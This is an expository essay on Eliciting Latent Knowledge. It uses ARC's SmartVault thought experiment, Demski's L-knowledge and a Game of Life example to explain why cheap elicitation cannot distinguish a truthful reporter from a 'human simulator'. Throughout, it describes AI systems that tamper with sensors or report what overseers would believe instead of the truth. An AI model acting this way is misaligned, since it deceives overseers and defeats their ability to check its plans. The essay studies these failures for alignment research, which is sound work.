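# Why cheap elicitation fails to separate truthful reporters from human simulators

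## Two reporters that give the same answers in training

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a trained machine-learning model to report what it has inferred about the world, including facts that never appear in its ordinary outputs. A model that forecasts video, for instance, may have to track events off screen to predict the frames correctly. Whatever it tracks and uses without stating is its latent knowledge. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on keeping AI systems in line with what people intend, set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), and most later arguments about ELK start from that report.

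Under one proposed test, a model knows a fact if a short, fast program can read the fact out of the model's internal state. But a program can also pass this test by working out what a person would say, without reporting anything the model has inferred, and such a program may well be shorter and faster than one that reports what the model knows. ARC's running example shows how this could happen.

### The SmartVault

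The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and many other sensors and actuators. Its owners cannot operate them all well enough to stop a clever thief, so they build an AI system to do it. At the core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure looks for the actions whose predicted footage people would like best.

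Many of those action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge a plan by its footage. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an introduction to the problem, Scott Alexander imagines a thief taping a photograph of the diamond to the front of the lens. The footage looks fine, so the observer gives a good rating, and training pushes the system toward helping thieves tape up photographs. Christiano and his co-authors think it is sensible to add cameras that watch each other or ask people to look harder, but they won't rely on these measures because they may fail against elaborate enough plans. They also dislike the idea of adding sensor after sensor to protect a diamond from the vault's own AI.

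If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the diamond has gone, something inside it must reflect the tampering. The reporter, an extra output part that shares the predictor's internal calculations, is meant to use that information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

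The reporter also needs training, and people called labelers supply or grade the answers. They can't do this reliably for plans they can't follow, so the obvious first method is to have a weak AI run the vault in ways simple enough for people to see exactly what happened, and to train the reporter on those cases. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only clumsily. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly when the plans get harder. ARC finds this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to build an understanding of the situation, and the most natural way to answer might be to translate that understanding.

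### How the predictor and the labeler reason

To describe precisely what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the labeler both reason with a Bayes net. This is a graph in which arrows run from each variable to the ones that depend on it, and each dependence has probabilities attached.

The labeler's net could have just three variables, which record whether the diamond is in the room, whether somebody has secretly doctored the camera, and whether the footage shows a diamond. Arrows run from the first two to the third. The footage shows whatever is in the room unless the camera has been doctored, in which case it always shows a diamond. Suppose the labeler thinks, before watching, that the robbery has a 10% chance of succeeding and that doctoring has a chance of 1 in 1,000, independent of the robbery. The footage then shows a diamond. Either the diamond is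 there (probability 0.9), or it is gone and the camera has been doctored (0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001). The chance that it is gone is therefore 0.0001 / 0.9001, or roughly 1 in 9,000, so the labeler reasonably answers that the diamond is still there.

Working back from evidence to its causes like this is called inference. It is trivial with three variables but can take a great deal of computation with millions, because it requires finding the best explanations for the evidence.

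The predictor does something similar in a different net. It fixes the opening footage and the actions at their known values, calculates probabilities for all its other variables, and reads off a forecast of the remaining footage. Those other variables could be anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor can also use the actions. If a long string of commands loads a recorded picture into the camera, the predictor's variables reflect this. The labeler has seen the same commands but can't interpret them, so the labeler's probability is still 1 in 9,000.

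### The two reporters

The truthful reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, starts from the probabilities the predictor has calculated for its own variables. For each human concept, it applies a function that converts the relevant predictor variables into a value for that concept, and it then answers using the concepts relevant to the question. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the labeler has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack." The reporter searches the points for the diamond and picks the labeler's value that matches its location.

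The human simulator uses only the opening footage, the actions and the forecast of the remaining footage from the predictor, and ignores everything else the predictor has worked out. It runs the labeler's inference on these inputs and gives the answer the labeler would have given.

Nobody has a general recipe for the functions the truthful reporter needs, and ARC says so, but in a small enough world one can write both reporters down. ARC does this for John Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules that depend on their neighbors. The predictor has learned the rules and holds a probability P(w) for each history w of the grid that fits the observations so far. The people in this world never see a cell. They see the total number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and from the way the totals change they infer objects, such as a thing of size five that drifts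 diagonally. For the question "what is the probability that this object is at this place at this time?", the reporters calculate:

- Truthful reporter: the sum over all w of P(w) × [1 if the object's cell pattern is there in w, 0 if not]
- Human simulator: the sum over all w of P(w) × H(the object is there, given the block totals in w)

H is the probability a person in that world would assign based on the totals alone. Two histories with the same totals have the same H, even if their cells differ.

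In an easy vault case, the weak AI leaves a door open and a robber carries off the diamond in full view. The truthful reporter answers "no" because the diamond is in the robber's pack. The human simulator also answers "no," because a person watching the forecast footage would see an empty pedestal and conclude that the diamond is gone. If the robber had fled empty-handed, both would have answered "yes."

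Suppose the stronger AI finds the plan that loads a recorded picture into the camera while the robber leaves with the diamond. The truthful reporter still finds the diamond in the robber's pack and answers "no." The human simulator gets footage of a diamond and a string of commands that mean nothing to the labeler, so it repeats the calculation above and answers "yes." Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews the proposals from a 2022 contest, makes the same point with two worlds that have identical footage. The diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, but the human simulator answers "yes" in both.

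*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) implements this kind of hidden tampering in code. The vault is a short program holding a list of items, and three measurements replace the camera: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond." In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, and the program's protector has rewritten the vault so that the other two measurements are also positive even though the diamond is gone.

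### Why the training answers cannot decide

Training adjusts the reporter to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers fall short of the labelers' standard. When the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator copies them and gets a lower loss than the truthful reporter. Even if the labelers make no mistakes, the truth matches what the labeler believes in every training case, so both reporters answer perfectly and have the same loss. More data of the same kind doesn't change this. As Alexander puts it, a million cases in which the diamond is safe and people approve fail to separate "the diamond is safe" from "people think the diamond is safe."

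The same ambiguity arises outside the vault example. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learns to say whether pieces of code are correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model could learn to predict whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, and either policy is optimal in training. The two policies give different answers on code with failures too subtle for the engineer to catch. Friedl and colleagues build an impossibility theorem on this kind of ambiguity.

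Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, yet machine learning still works. ARC sets aside contrived reporters, such as one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022 and then says "banana," because ordinary methods of favoring simpler models should eliminate them. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because its rule has no odd exception for a preference for simplicity to remove. Labelers produced the training answers by looking at footage and drawing conclusions, and a reporter that does the same is in a sense the most faithful copy of the process that made the data.

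So for training to find the truthful reporter, something besides the answers has to favor it, such as its length, its running time or the parts of the predictor it reads. If training finds a human simulator instead, a plan that fools the labeler also gets a reassuring answer from the reporter, and the search again favors tampering.

### Why a merely possible case counts

Nothing so far shows that real training would pick the human simulator. ARC's argument doesn't depend on that, because ARC describes its research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a way it could fail. The breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the labeler might reason, and the builder says what the reporter ought to do in that case. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the method could produce instead. The builder may ask for details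 and try to show that the case is incoherent or that the method would find the good reporter after all. If that fails, the builder needs a new method. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the breaker's most general move is to suppose that you "get what you train for", meaning a model that picks its outputs to minimize whatever loss the builder wrote down.

The breaker has limits as well. The bad answer must be plainly wrong, and the model must be able to interpret the question and have the information to answer it correctly. A case where someone steals the diamond and leaves a fake qualifies, but one where its carbon atoms are replaced one at a time over many years does not, because people could disagree about whether it is still the same diamond. The story must also be consistent. *My research methodology* describes a failure story in which an AI simulates the world's physics in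 full detail. Christiano had to drop it because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it simulates, but a version with a coarser, still alien model avoided this problem.

ARC rejects a method that fails even in a far-fetched case, mainly because a method that works on systems of roughly human ability may stop working soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and little time to find another. It is also much quicker to think up one way for a method to fail than to find out how the method behaves. Christiano and colleagues accept that no neural network reasons by tidy inference in a Bayes net. They reply that a messy predictor probably does something similar some of the time, and that it would be strange for a sound method to fail on the tidy case and succeed on the messy one.

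That reply seems right about where the burden of proof lies. But a method could work because of some regularity in real networks that the toy cases lack, and the Alignment Research Center concedes that its approach may miss such methods completely. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't measure how often training goes wrong in practice.

### Reporters that reason for themselves

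*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post written after the contest was announced, argues that the fault lies in the training rather than in a desire to please people, which the name "human simulator" suggests. It considers a model trained directly, without a predictor, on questions that people can answer, with no mistakes in the answers. The post's guess is that this model would sooner learn to work out the answers than to predict what people think, because predicting adds a step. The model would still fail on questions far beyond human ability, because nothing in its training gave it the means to answer them.

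The predictor is meant to help the reporter answer questions, but it helps only if the reporter reads it. When the predictor is huge and its concepts are unfamiliar to people, working out an answer from the raw inputs may be simpler than finding the right translation of those concepts. A reporter that works from the raw inputs may reason much as people do, which is the case ARC describes, or in some other way that happens to give correct answers to every question the labelers could check.

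Friedl and colleagues widen the idea differently, with an "evaluation simulator" that gives whatever answer the evaluation mechanism would mark as true, whether or not that mechanism is a person. They also describe the failure as one of goals, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal outside training, whereas the forum post attributes it to the reporter's structure. The goal-based account may suit an agent with aims of its own, but the structural account seems a better fit for a small program attached to a predictor. The structural account matters in practice because a reporter that does its own reasoning need not contain a model of the labeler. A search for such a model could therefore find nothing, even though the reporter still makes no use of what the predictor has inferred about the diamond.

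## Defining knowledge by the cost of eliciting it, and what the definition leaves out

The SmartVault story assumes that the predictor knows the diamond is gone. But a predictor is a huge collection of numbers, and a lot follows from those numbers that nobody would call knowledge. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI alignment, considered what should count as the predictor's knowledge in response to ARC's report. ARC wants a method that works even if the correct translation of the predictor's state is arbitrarily complex, and Demski pointed out that no search can be relied on to find a program of unlimited complexity. So he looked for an account of what the predictor knows that would limit how hard the translation could be.

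### Three levels of knowledge

Demski described three levels and numbered them by how hard they are to compute, with level 3 the hardest.

At level 3, the predictor knows whatever is correlated with its activity. The definition uses a probability distribution that covers both the world and the predictor's execution trace, which is the full record of the steps in its calculation. Everything about the world that this distribution lets one infer from the trace counts as known. The definition is easy to state, but it counts far too much as knowledge. For example, if the predictor has worked out how a long line of dominoes is set up, then at level 3 it also knows how they will fall, even if it has never done that calculation. The reporter has to do the calculation instead. Demski objects that such a reporter might have to simulate the world in great detail. He doesn't mind that it would know too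 much, because the danger lies in facts that the predictor has and people lack.

At level 2, the predictor knows something if a computationally close version of it could report it. Demski's example is a book that explains SuperSort, an imaginary sorting algorithm faster than any real one. Someone who owns the book can write SuperSort in a practical sense, by looking it up. Someone with an encrypted copy and no key can't. Yet an observer with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so the two copies may be equally informative by Claude Shannon's standard measure of information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that depends on what the observer can compute. Under this measure, unlike Shannon's, computation can create information, and decrypting the book would be a natural example. Level 2 applies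 much the same idea to a predictor, with the reporter as the observer.

Level 1 adds that the predictor must know what it knows. Demski imagines being deluded into thinking that water is made of tiny demons, while all his predictions about water match ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of him could answer chemistry questions correctly, so he has level 2 knowledge of chemistry but doesn't know that he has it. He suggests that deception takes level 1 knowledge, since a deceiver has to know that it could have told the truth. If so, one might prevent deception without solving the harder versions of ELK. He also hoped that level 1 would limit the computation needed to find the right translation, whereas level 2 limits only the computation needed to run it. But he had no formal definition, and the vault can fail without deception. A predictor that only forecasts footage may have no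 representation of its own knowledge, and the search can still pick a plan that loses the diamond.

### L-knowledge

Demski did give a provisional definition for level 2, which he called L-knowledge. Take a yes-or-no variable X, such as "the diamond is in the room." A candidate program reads the predictor's execution trace in some situation and prints two bits:

- The first bit is 1 if the program can decide X in this situation, and 0 if it can't.
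- The second bit gives the value of X, and it counts only if the first bit is 1.

Let K be the program's length and T its running time. The predictor has L-knowledge of X in a situation if some program prints 1 as its first bit there, is right about X in every situation where it prints 1 as its first bit, and satisfies

K + log T < L.

For a program of length 6 that runs for T = 8 steps, length plus log T is 6 + 3 = 9, with logarithms to base 2, so the program gives L-knowledge for any L above 9. The logarithm puts length and time on a comparable scale. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs a blind search would have to try, and each extra unit of log T doubles how long it would have to run the program. The sum is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time such a search would take to find the answer.

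The first bit lets a program decline to answer. Without it, a program would have to be right about X in every situation, including those where the predictor has no information about X, and hardly anything would count as known. Under Demski's definition, a program must still be right in every case it accepts. If it only had to be right in the situation at hand, everything would count as known, because one very short program always prints 1, another always prints 0, and one of them must be right. Neither program meets Demski's requirement if it accepts every case and X varies.

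The definition still has a loophole, because a program can accept just one situation. Suppose 30 bits of the trace are enough to distinguish all the possible situations of the vault. A program could store the 30 bits for one situation along with the correct answer, print that answer when the trace matches, and opt out otherwise. It would never be wrong, and it would need only a little more than 30 bits. So once L is comfortably above 30, the predictor counts as knowing everything about that situation, including things it has never represented. Demski saw this and accepted it, again because counting too much as knowledge is the safer mistake.

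He was more worried that the definition might count too little as knowledge. A translation that is right 95% of the time does not count at all, because it is sometimes wrong in cases it accepts. He mentioned a relaxed version that would allow some errors but didn't develop it, though it is probably the version that matters for real neural networks.

Planning raises a similar worry. In one of Demski's examples, a burglar uses an undetectable trick on the sensors to take the diamond, and the vault's AI understands what is happening but does nothing because its reward isn't affected. L-knowledge fits this case well, because it gives a meaning to the complaint that the AI "could have" taken the theft into account. It means that a variant of the AI obtainable at low L would have done so. In another example, the AI itself launches the vault into space with the diamond inside while the sensors keep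 showing that all is well, so the AI's own plan relies on the hidden fact. Demski conjectured that when a system's plans depend on X, so that it would act differently if X were different, it has L-knowledge of X for some fairly low L. He didn't prove this, so a dangerous plan could depend on facts that no program can read out at low L.

### Measuring the effort in bits

The idea of measuring how hard it is to extract something from a model is older than ELK. Researchers often use a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from another model's internal states. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the usual accuracy score with a count of bits. Alice has a list of internal states and their correct labels, Bob has only the states, and the measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover the labels. It reflects both how accurate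 a probe is and how much effort it takes to reach that accuracy.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use a related count to study whether fine-tuning, meaning further training on a particular task, brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. They add up the model's loss on each example, recorded just before it trains on that example, then subtract the number of examples times the final model's average loss on new data. The result is how much useful structure the training has put into the model's parameters. If the losses on four examples were 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 bits and the final average was 0.2, the result would be 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6 bits. Bringing out a latent ability may take very little data, while teaching a new one is harder.

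Neither count can separate the truthful reporter from the human simulator, because both counts start from labels that the two reporters match equally well. A small number of bits shows that the labels were easy to elicit from the model, but not whether they depend on what is true or on what a human would believe.

### The central argument

The same difficulty applies to L-knowledge and to any other test that looks for a cheap program. Step by step, the argument is:

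1. "The diamond is safe" and "the labeler would say the diamond is safe" are two different variables, because some plans make the second true and the first false.
2. Each may have a cheap program that computes it from the predictor's trace.
3. A low cost shows that a short, fast program exists. It doesn't settle which of the two variables the program reports.
4. The labels can't settle this either, because the two variables agree in every case that the labelers judge correctly.
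5. So a cheap program that matches all the labels may be a human simulator, and finding one doesn't show that anybody has elicited what the predictor knows about the diamond.

Strictly speaking, the human simulator doesn't meet the definition of L-knowledge for the diamond. It answers "yes" when the camera is playing a recording and the diamond is gone, so it is wrong in a case it accepts. It does establish L-knowledge of the labeler's verdict. But to rule it out as a reporter on the diamond, somebody would have to know the truth in the tampered case, and people who knew that wouldn't need the reporter. The opt-out bit doesn't help much. A simulator could accept only the cases where the labeler is confident, but these can include a case where the labeler puts the chance of theft at 1 in 9,000 and the diamond is gone.

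*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that some states represent things without being beliefs, because a belief has truth as its standard and is defective when it is false. A state that represents what the labeler would say is accurate even when the labeler is fooled. The reporter makes an error only when it offers what the labeler would say as an answer to a question about the diamond.

Friedl and colleagues give formal support for the fourth step. They consider training in which the reward follows the best guess of an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. They prove that if the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce one that copies the evaluator instead of an honest one. The proof assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same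 variables, so the labels are ambiguous even without the translation problem that ARC worries about.

The theorem shows only that such an agent may result, not how likely that is. It also applies only to indifferent methods, and a method that prefers reporters that require fewer resources isn't indifferent. This preference could therefore still help.

The second step is the most open to doubt, because nobody has shown that a large predictor would have a cheap program for each variable. If the human simulator were always expensive and the truthful reporter always cheap, low cost would be good evidence of truthfulness.

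### Threshold and ranking

We can set a threshold L and accept any reporter that agrees with the labels and costs less than L, or we can rank all the reporters that agree with the labels and choose the one with the lowest cost. The proposals in ARC's report mostly use ranking. Christiano and colleagues describe training that minimizes the sum of the reporter's loss on the questions and a penalty, called a regularizer, so when two reporters answer equally well, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total and is chosen.

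The numbers below are invented. They describe three imaginary vaults, and in each one both reporters match every label.

| Vault | Reporter | K | T | log₂ T | K + log₂ T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Truthful reporter | 30 | 4,096 | 12 | 42 |
| A | Human simulator | 24 | 1,024 | 10 | 34 |
| B | Truthful reporter | 20 | 256 | 8 | 28 |
| B | Human simulator | 25 | 32,768 | 15 | 40 |
| C | Truthful reporter | 30 | 64 | 6 | 36 |
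| C | Human simulator | 22 | 65,536 | 16 | 38 |

In vault A, no threshold L passes only the truthful reporter. If L is 34 or less, neither reporter passes. If L is above 34 and at most 42, only the human simulator passes, and if L is above 42, both pass. Ranking the reporters by ease of elicitation also fails, because the simulator is easier to elicit.

In vault B, ranking picks the truthful reporter, whose cost is 28, over the human simulator, whose cost is 40. A threshold L could also separate them, but only if it happened to be set above 28 and no higher than 40. With L at 45, both reporters pass again. Ranking doesn't require anyone to know the costs in advance, as long as the truthful reporter's is lower.

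But ranking programs by the resources they need always produces a winner. Even if the predictor had no information about the diamond, some program that fits the labels would rank first, and it would still answer questions. With a threshold, we can at least conclude that no program within the limit was found and that the predictor may not have the knowledge. Ranking is therefore a way to choose a reporter, but a poor way to find out whether there is any knowledge to report.

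Vault C shows that the ranking of the two reporters can depend on the formula. The truthful reporter is slightly ahead under K + log T, but the simulator is ahead if only length counts. The logarithm also shrinks differences in speed, so being about a thousand times faster offsets only ten bits of length for the truthful reporter.

Even with the right formula, the truthful reporter has to score better than every other program that fits the labels, including programs that do their own inference without modeling the labeler. Training also has to find the best-scoring program, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee because it improves a network through many small adjustments. Which reporter scores better depends on things like the size of the predictor and how hard the labeler's inferences are.

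### Knowledge as use

ARC's own idea of knowledge doesn't involve cost. Christiano and his co-authors have no formal definition and don't expect one until somebody solves the problem. Instead, they list signs that together make a strong case that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. Several of these signs make the limits on the breaker's cases more specific. For instance, the question should concern something definite in the world, with observable effects that people roughly understand.

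The other signs are about the model's calculation. The model's training task must depend on the fact in question. Some feature of the calculation must reliably correlate with that fact, and this correlation must be why the model gets a lower loss. In the particular case, the model's output should also score much better than it would have if its answer had been true.

When a plan loads a recorded picture into the camera, some feature of the predictor's calculation tracks the recording, and this lets the predictor correctly forecast footage of a diamond. If the camera were working normally, it would show an empty pedestal and the forecast would be badly wrong. So by ARC's standard, the predictor knows about the tampering.

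This standard can separate the two variables, which ease of elicitation can't do. The labeler's opinion doesn't affect what a camera in an empty room will show, so a predictor that forecasts only this footage gets no lower loss by working the opinion out. By ARC's standard, the opinion is therefore not part of the predictor's knowledge, even if a very short program could compute it. The difference is less clear when the predictor also has to forecast what people do and say.

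The standard applies to the predictor, but training has to choose a reporter, which can ignore a fact that the predictor uses. ARC admits that it doesn't know how to test for these signs in an arbitrary case.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes something similar for language models that is closer to a test. It gives four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them more or less fully. The use requirement is close to ARC's standard, since the model must use its internal marking of a sentence as true or false to produce its output. The usual ways to find out what people believe, such as offering bets, don't carry over, because a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can change a model's internal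 state directly and see whether its output changes. A change in output would be evidence that the model uses the representation, though someone would still have to establish what the representation is about.

Once the recording is playing, what happens to the diamond in the vault doesn't affect the footage, so the predictor could stop tracking the diamond without increasing its loss. Because ARC defines knowledge by use, the predictor would then count as knowing that the footage is false, but it might not count as knowing whether the diamond is gone. Knowing that the footage is false is often enough, because a report that the camera isn't showing the real room gives people a reason to reject the plan. Tracking the diamond would also help the predictor if it must forecast later footage that reveals the theft. Still, people could care about a plain fact that the predictor doesn't use, and the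 reporter wouldn't be at fault for leaving it out.

In a reply to Demski, Christiano considered this standard narrower than Demski's level 2, since the model must use the knowledge. He didn't think it was either narrower or broader than level 1, because a model can act on an estimate of X without being aware of doing so. He also agreed that the standard isn't well defined, and called this the main way in which ELK isn't well defined.

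They disagreed about whether ELK is hopeless when the correct translation can be arbitrarily complex. Christiano answered that the translation can grow without limit and still be small compared with the predictor. Suppose it always has 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. A predictor with a trillion parameters would then need a translation with a billion. A bigger predictor would need a bigger translation, but training the two together might take little more compute than training the predictor alone. Defining knowledge by use makes this more plausible. If the predictor knows only what it uses, the translation may not need to be more complex than the part of the predictor that uses that knowledge, plus an amount that depends on how people think.

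People will ask about things the predictor never had to work out. For example, it may represent where the diamond is and where the vault's walls are without ever comparing them. The reporter can easily make this comparison, but other questions could need much longer calculations, with no obvious limit on their length. If such answers count as knowledge, there is no longer a bound on complexity, and if they don't, a reporter could leave out things that people would expect it to say.

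Demski thought a good definition might lead fairly directly to a solution. Christiano preferred to postpone the borderline cases, because every method so far fails in cases where nobody doubts that the predictor knows. He added that arguments that ELK is impossible, by contrast, often rely on cases where it isn't clear what the model knows. Christiano seems right about the vault, since nobody needs a definition to see that "yes" is the wrong answer when the predictor has tracked the diamond into the robber's pack. But a definition matters when someone presents a program that takes little compute as evidence that a model knows something, because the claim then depends on what counts as knowing.

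### Making the labeler's answers come out true

The bad reporter discussed so far ignores most of the predictor's state. A reporter that translates the state faithfully can also give wrong answers, because what counts as a faithful translation depends on the meanings it assigns to words.

Logicians separate a sentence from its interpretation, which assigns each word to something in a domain. Here the sentences are the labeler's answers, and the domain is the predictor's state. The reporter supplies the interpretation, for example by mapping "diamond" to one of the predictor's variables. Training rewards it for an interpretation that makes the labeler's answers true, which may not be the one people intend.

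Suppose the predictor has one variable for whether the diamond is in the room and another for whether the footage shows a diamond. Consider three situations:

| Situation | Diamond in the room | Diamond in the footage | Labeler's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| The robber takes it while a recording plays | No | Yes | Yes |

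A reporter can take "the diamond is in the room" to refer to the variable in the second or third column. If training includes only the first two situations, both interpretations fit. If it includes the last situation with the labeler's mistaken answer, the footage variable fits better. A reporter that uses the footage variable takes "in the room" to mean "in the footage," so it never misstates what it finds in the predictor.

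In the extreme version, a reporter first works out what the labeler would say and then builds an interpretation that makes it true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some," has such an interpretation, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular predictor's state is a big enough domain, but a predictor with millions of variables provides a large one. Holding back some of the labels as a test may not expose the interpretation, because if it makes one set of answers true, it also makes true everything that follows logically from them.

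More labels and a penalty on complexity should remove many of the stranger interpretations. For example, one that assigned "diamond" to the predictor's variables for eggs could fit the labels only by coincidence, and further cases would probably contradict it. These measures are much less likely to remove the footage variable, which is simple and fits the labels for a systematic reason. Requiring that the predictor use the variable doesn't help either, because the predictor's purpose is to forecast the footage.

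A more direct repair is to train the reporter on labels for parts of the predictor's state instead of on answers about the vault. People who study the inner workings of neural networks could label those parts by what they represent. If they correctly identified the footage variable, a reporter that mistook it for the diamond's location would score worse. But the reporter would also copy any systematic mistakes these experts made, and the method works only if they can already interpret a fair amount of the predictor.

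## Counting program length

A human simulator needs the labeler's whole model of the world, along with its inference procedure, to answer as the labeler would. A truthful reporter can rely on the predictor for most of this and needs only a dictionary, the set of functions that translate the predictor's variables into human concepts. Because a dictionary seems shorter than a whole model of the world, Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing complexity to steer training toward the truthful reporter.

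*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* notes that a human simulator has to learn to reason as people do, even though the instruction "say what a person would say" is short. According to the post, answering correctly isn't in general much more complex than predicting people's answers. But a truthful reporter also has to translate out of the predictor's concepts, which may take a long program, so a penalty on program length works only if that translation is short.

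### A penalty on complexity

The penalty is an extra term in the training loss:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × R(θ)

θ stands for the reporter's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. R(θ) is the regularizer, and λ sets how much it counts. In ARC's pseudocode, λ is 0.1 and R is the squared L2 norm, the sum of the squared parameters. A reporter with the three parameters 3, −1 and 2 would have R = 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, which adds 1.4 to its loss.

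Any positive λ leads to the same choice between two reporters that match every label. But if λ is too large, a reporter that always answers "yes" could beat both, since it needs almost no parameters.

The squared norm is only a rough stand-in for program length. In a common type of network, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out of it changes the sum of squares but none of the answers. ARC says that this norm probably isn't the most realistic choice and that using it would require attention to the network's architecture. Other methods, such as stopping training early, can also favor simple reporters. ARC leaves the details open because it expects the same counterexample to defeat essentially all of these methods.

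One variant trains a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. Suppose the labeler's model takes 2,000 units of program, and the full dictionary has 300 concepts at 10 units each, or 3,000 units. If one reporter has to answer every question, the simulator is shorter. But a truthful reporter that only has to answer whether the diamond is in the room might need just four concepts, or 40 units. A simulator would still need much of its 2,000 units, because the labeler's answer about the diamond depends on what the labeler believes about cameras, thieves and so on. It could omit the parts that don't affect that answer, so the truthful reporter's advantage may be smaller than these numbers suggest.

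ARC argues that one trustworthy answer would help somewhat, even though people care about many questions. For example, one could train a general reporter that has to agree with the narrow ones.

### Why the dictionary may be longer

The counterexample is a predictor with a very large Bayes net. The simulator needs the labeler's model, an inference procedure and a way to extract the observations, none of which gets longer as the predictor grows. The dictionary does get longer, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on its length.

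Their example is a predictor that represents the world in low-level physics and a question about how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the dictionary has to specify which bodies make up a person. If it represents molecules, the dictionary also has to specify which arrangements of molecules make up a body, and atoms and fields add further layers. Eventually the simulator is shorter than the truthful reporter, even if the reporter only ever answers this one question. Christiano has also argued that leaving out the labeler's model shortens a truthful reporter by at most the length of that model, which is fixed, while the dictionary keeps getting longer.

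ARC admits that the physics example isn't particularly realistic, and that it can't be extended forever because the physical world has finite complexity. It is more worried about predictors whose concepts don't line up with ours in neat layers. ARC finds it plausible that a translation would already be quite complex for existing networks, because their inner workings look so complicated.

In an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano reached a similar conclusion with a different count. He compared two ways of answering a question q after the footage ω:

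- HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))
- IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

In the first formula, s is a possible history of the world in the labeler's terms, P gives the probability of each history, and O(s) is the footage that s would produce. Primed symbols are the same things in the AI's terms. The dictionary c turns the AI's histories into the labeler's, and Answer turns probabilities over the labeler's histories into words.

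On this count, HumanAnswer requires only the two world models, while IntendedAnswer also requires the dictionary c. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* explains why the two models might add no length: the AI already needs its own model to predict well and the labeler's model to understand questions that people ask in their own terms. The simulator then adds only the few bits needed to combine the models, whereas the whole dictionary counts as added length.

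Christiano had doubts about this, because the AI's model and c together mostly determine a model in human terms. A system that has c might not need to store the labeler's model separately, so c could save as much length as it adds. He guessed that it wouldn't, because people may have arrived at their model of the world by looking for simple ones that predict well. In that case, stating the model directly is already about as short as possible, and specifying it through c wouldn't make it shorter. But he called the whole argument "kind of shaky" and wanted to see it worked through in specific examples.

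### The Game of Life in detail

The Game of Life is one such example. Each cell of the grid has eight neighbors, and at every step:

- a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive;
- every other cell is dead at the next step.

The predictor discards every history of the grid that doesn't match the observed block totals, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining histories to sum to 1.

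The people in this world see only the totals, and they explain them with a catalog of objects:

| Object | Live cells | Behavior | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Collisions between objects |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active regions, on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active regions, on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active regions, on 3% of steps |
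| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers between these sizes | Active regions, on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active regions, on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column at speed 2 | Active regions, on 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "Stable" are catch-all categories for totals that people find confusing. Players of the game call D a glider. People reason much as the predictor does, except that their histories consist of objects. They discard the histories that don't fit the totals and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

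Written out as programs and slightly simplified, the two reporters calculate the probability that an object is at a given place and time like this:

```
truthful_reporter(P, object, place, time):
    pattern = cell_pattern(object)
    answer = 0
    for each cell history w:
        if w shows pattern at place and time:
            answer = answer + P(w)
    return answer

human_simulator(P, object, place, time):
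    answer = 0
    for each cell history w:
        H = labeler_inference(block_totals(w))
        for each object history v:
            if v has object at place and time:
                answer = answer + P(w) * H(v)
    return answer
```

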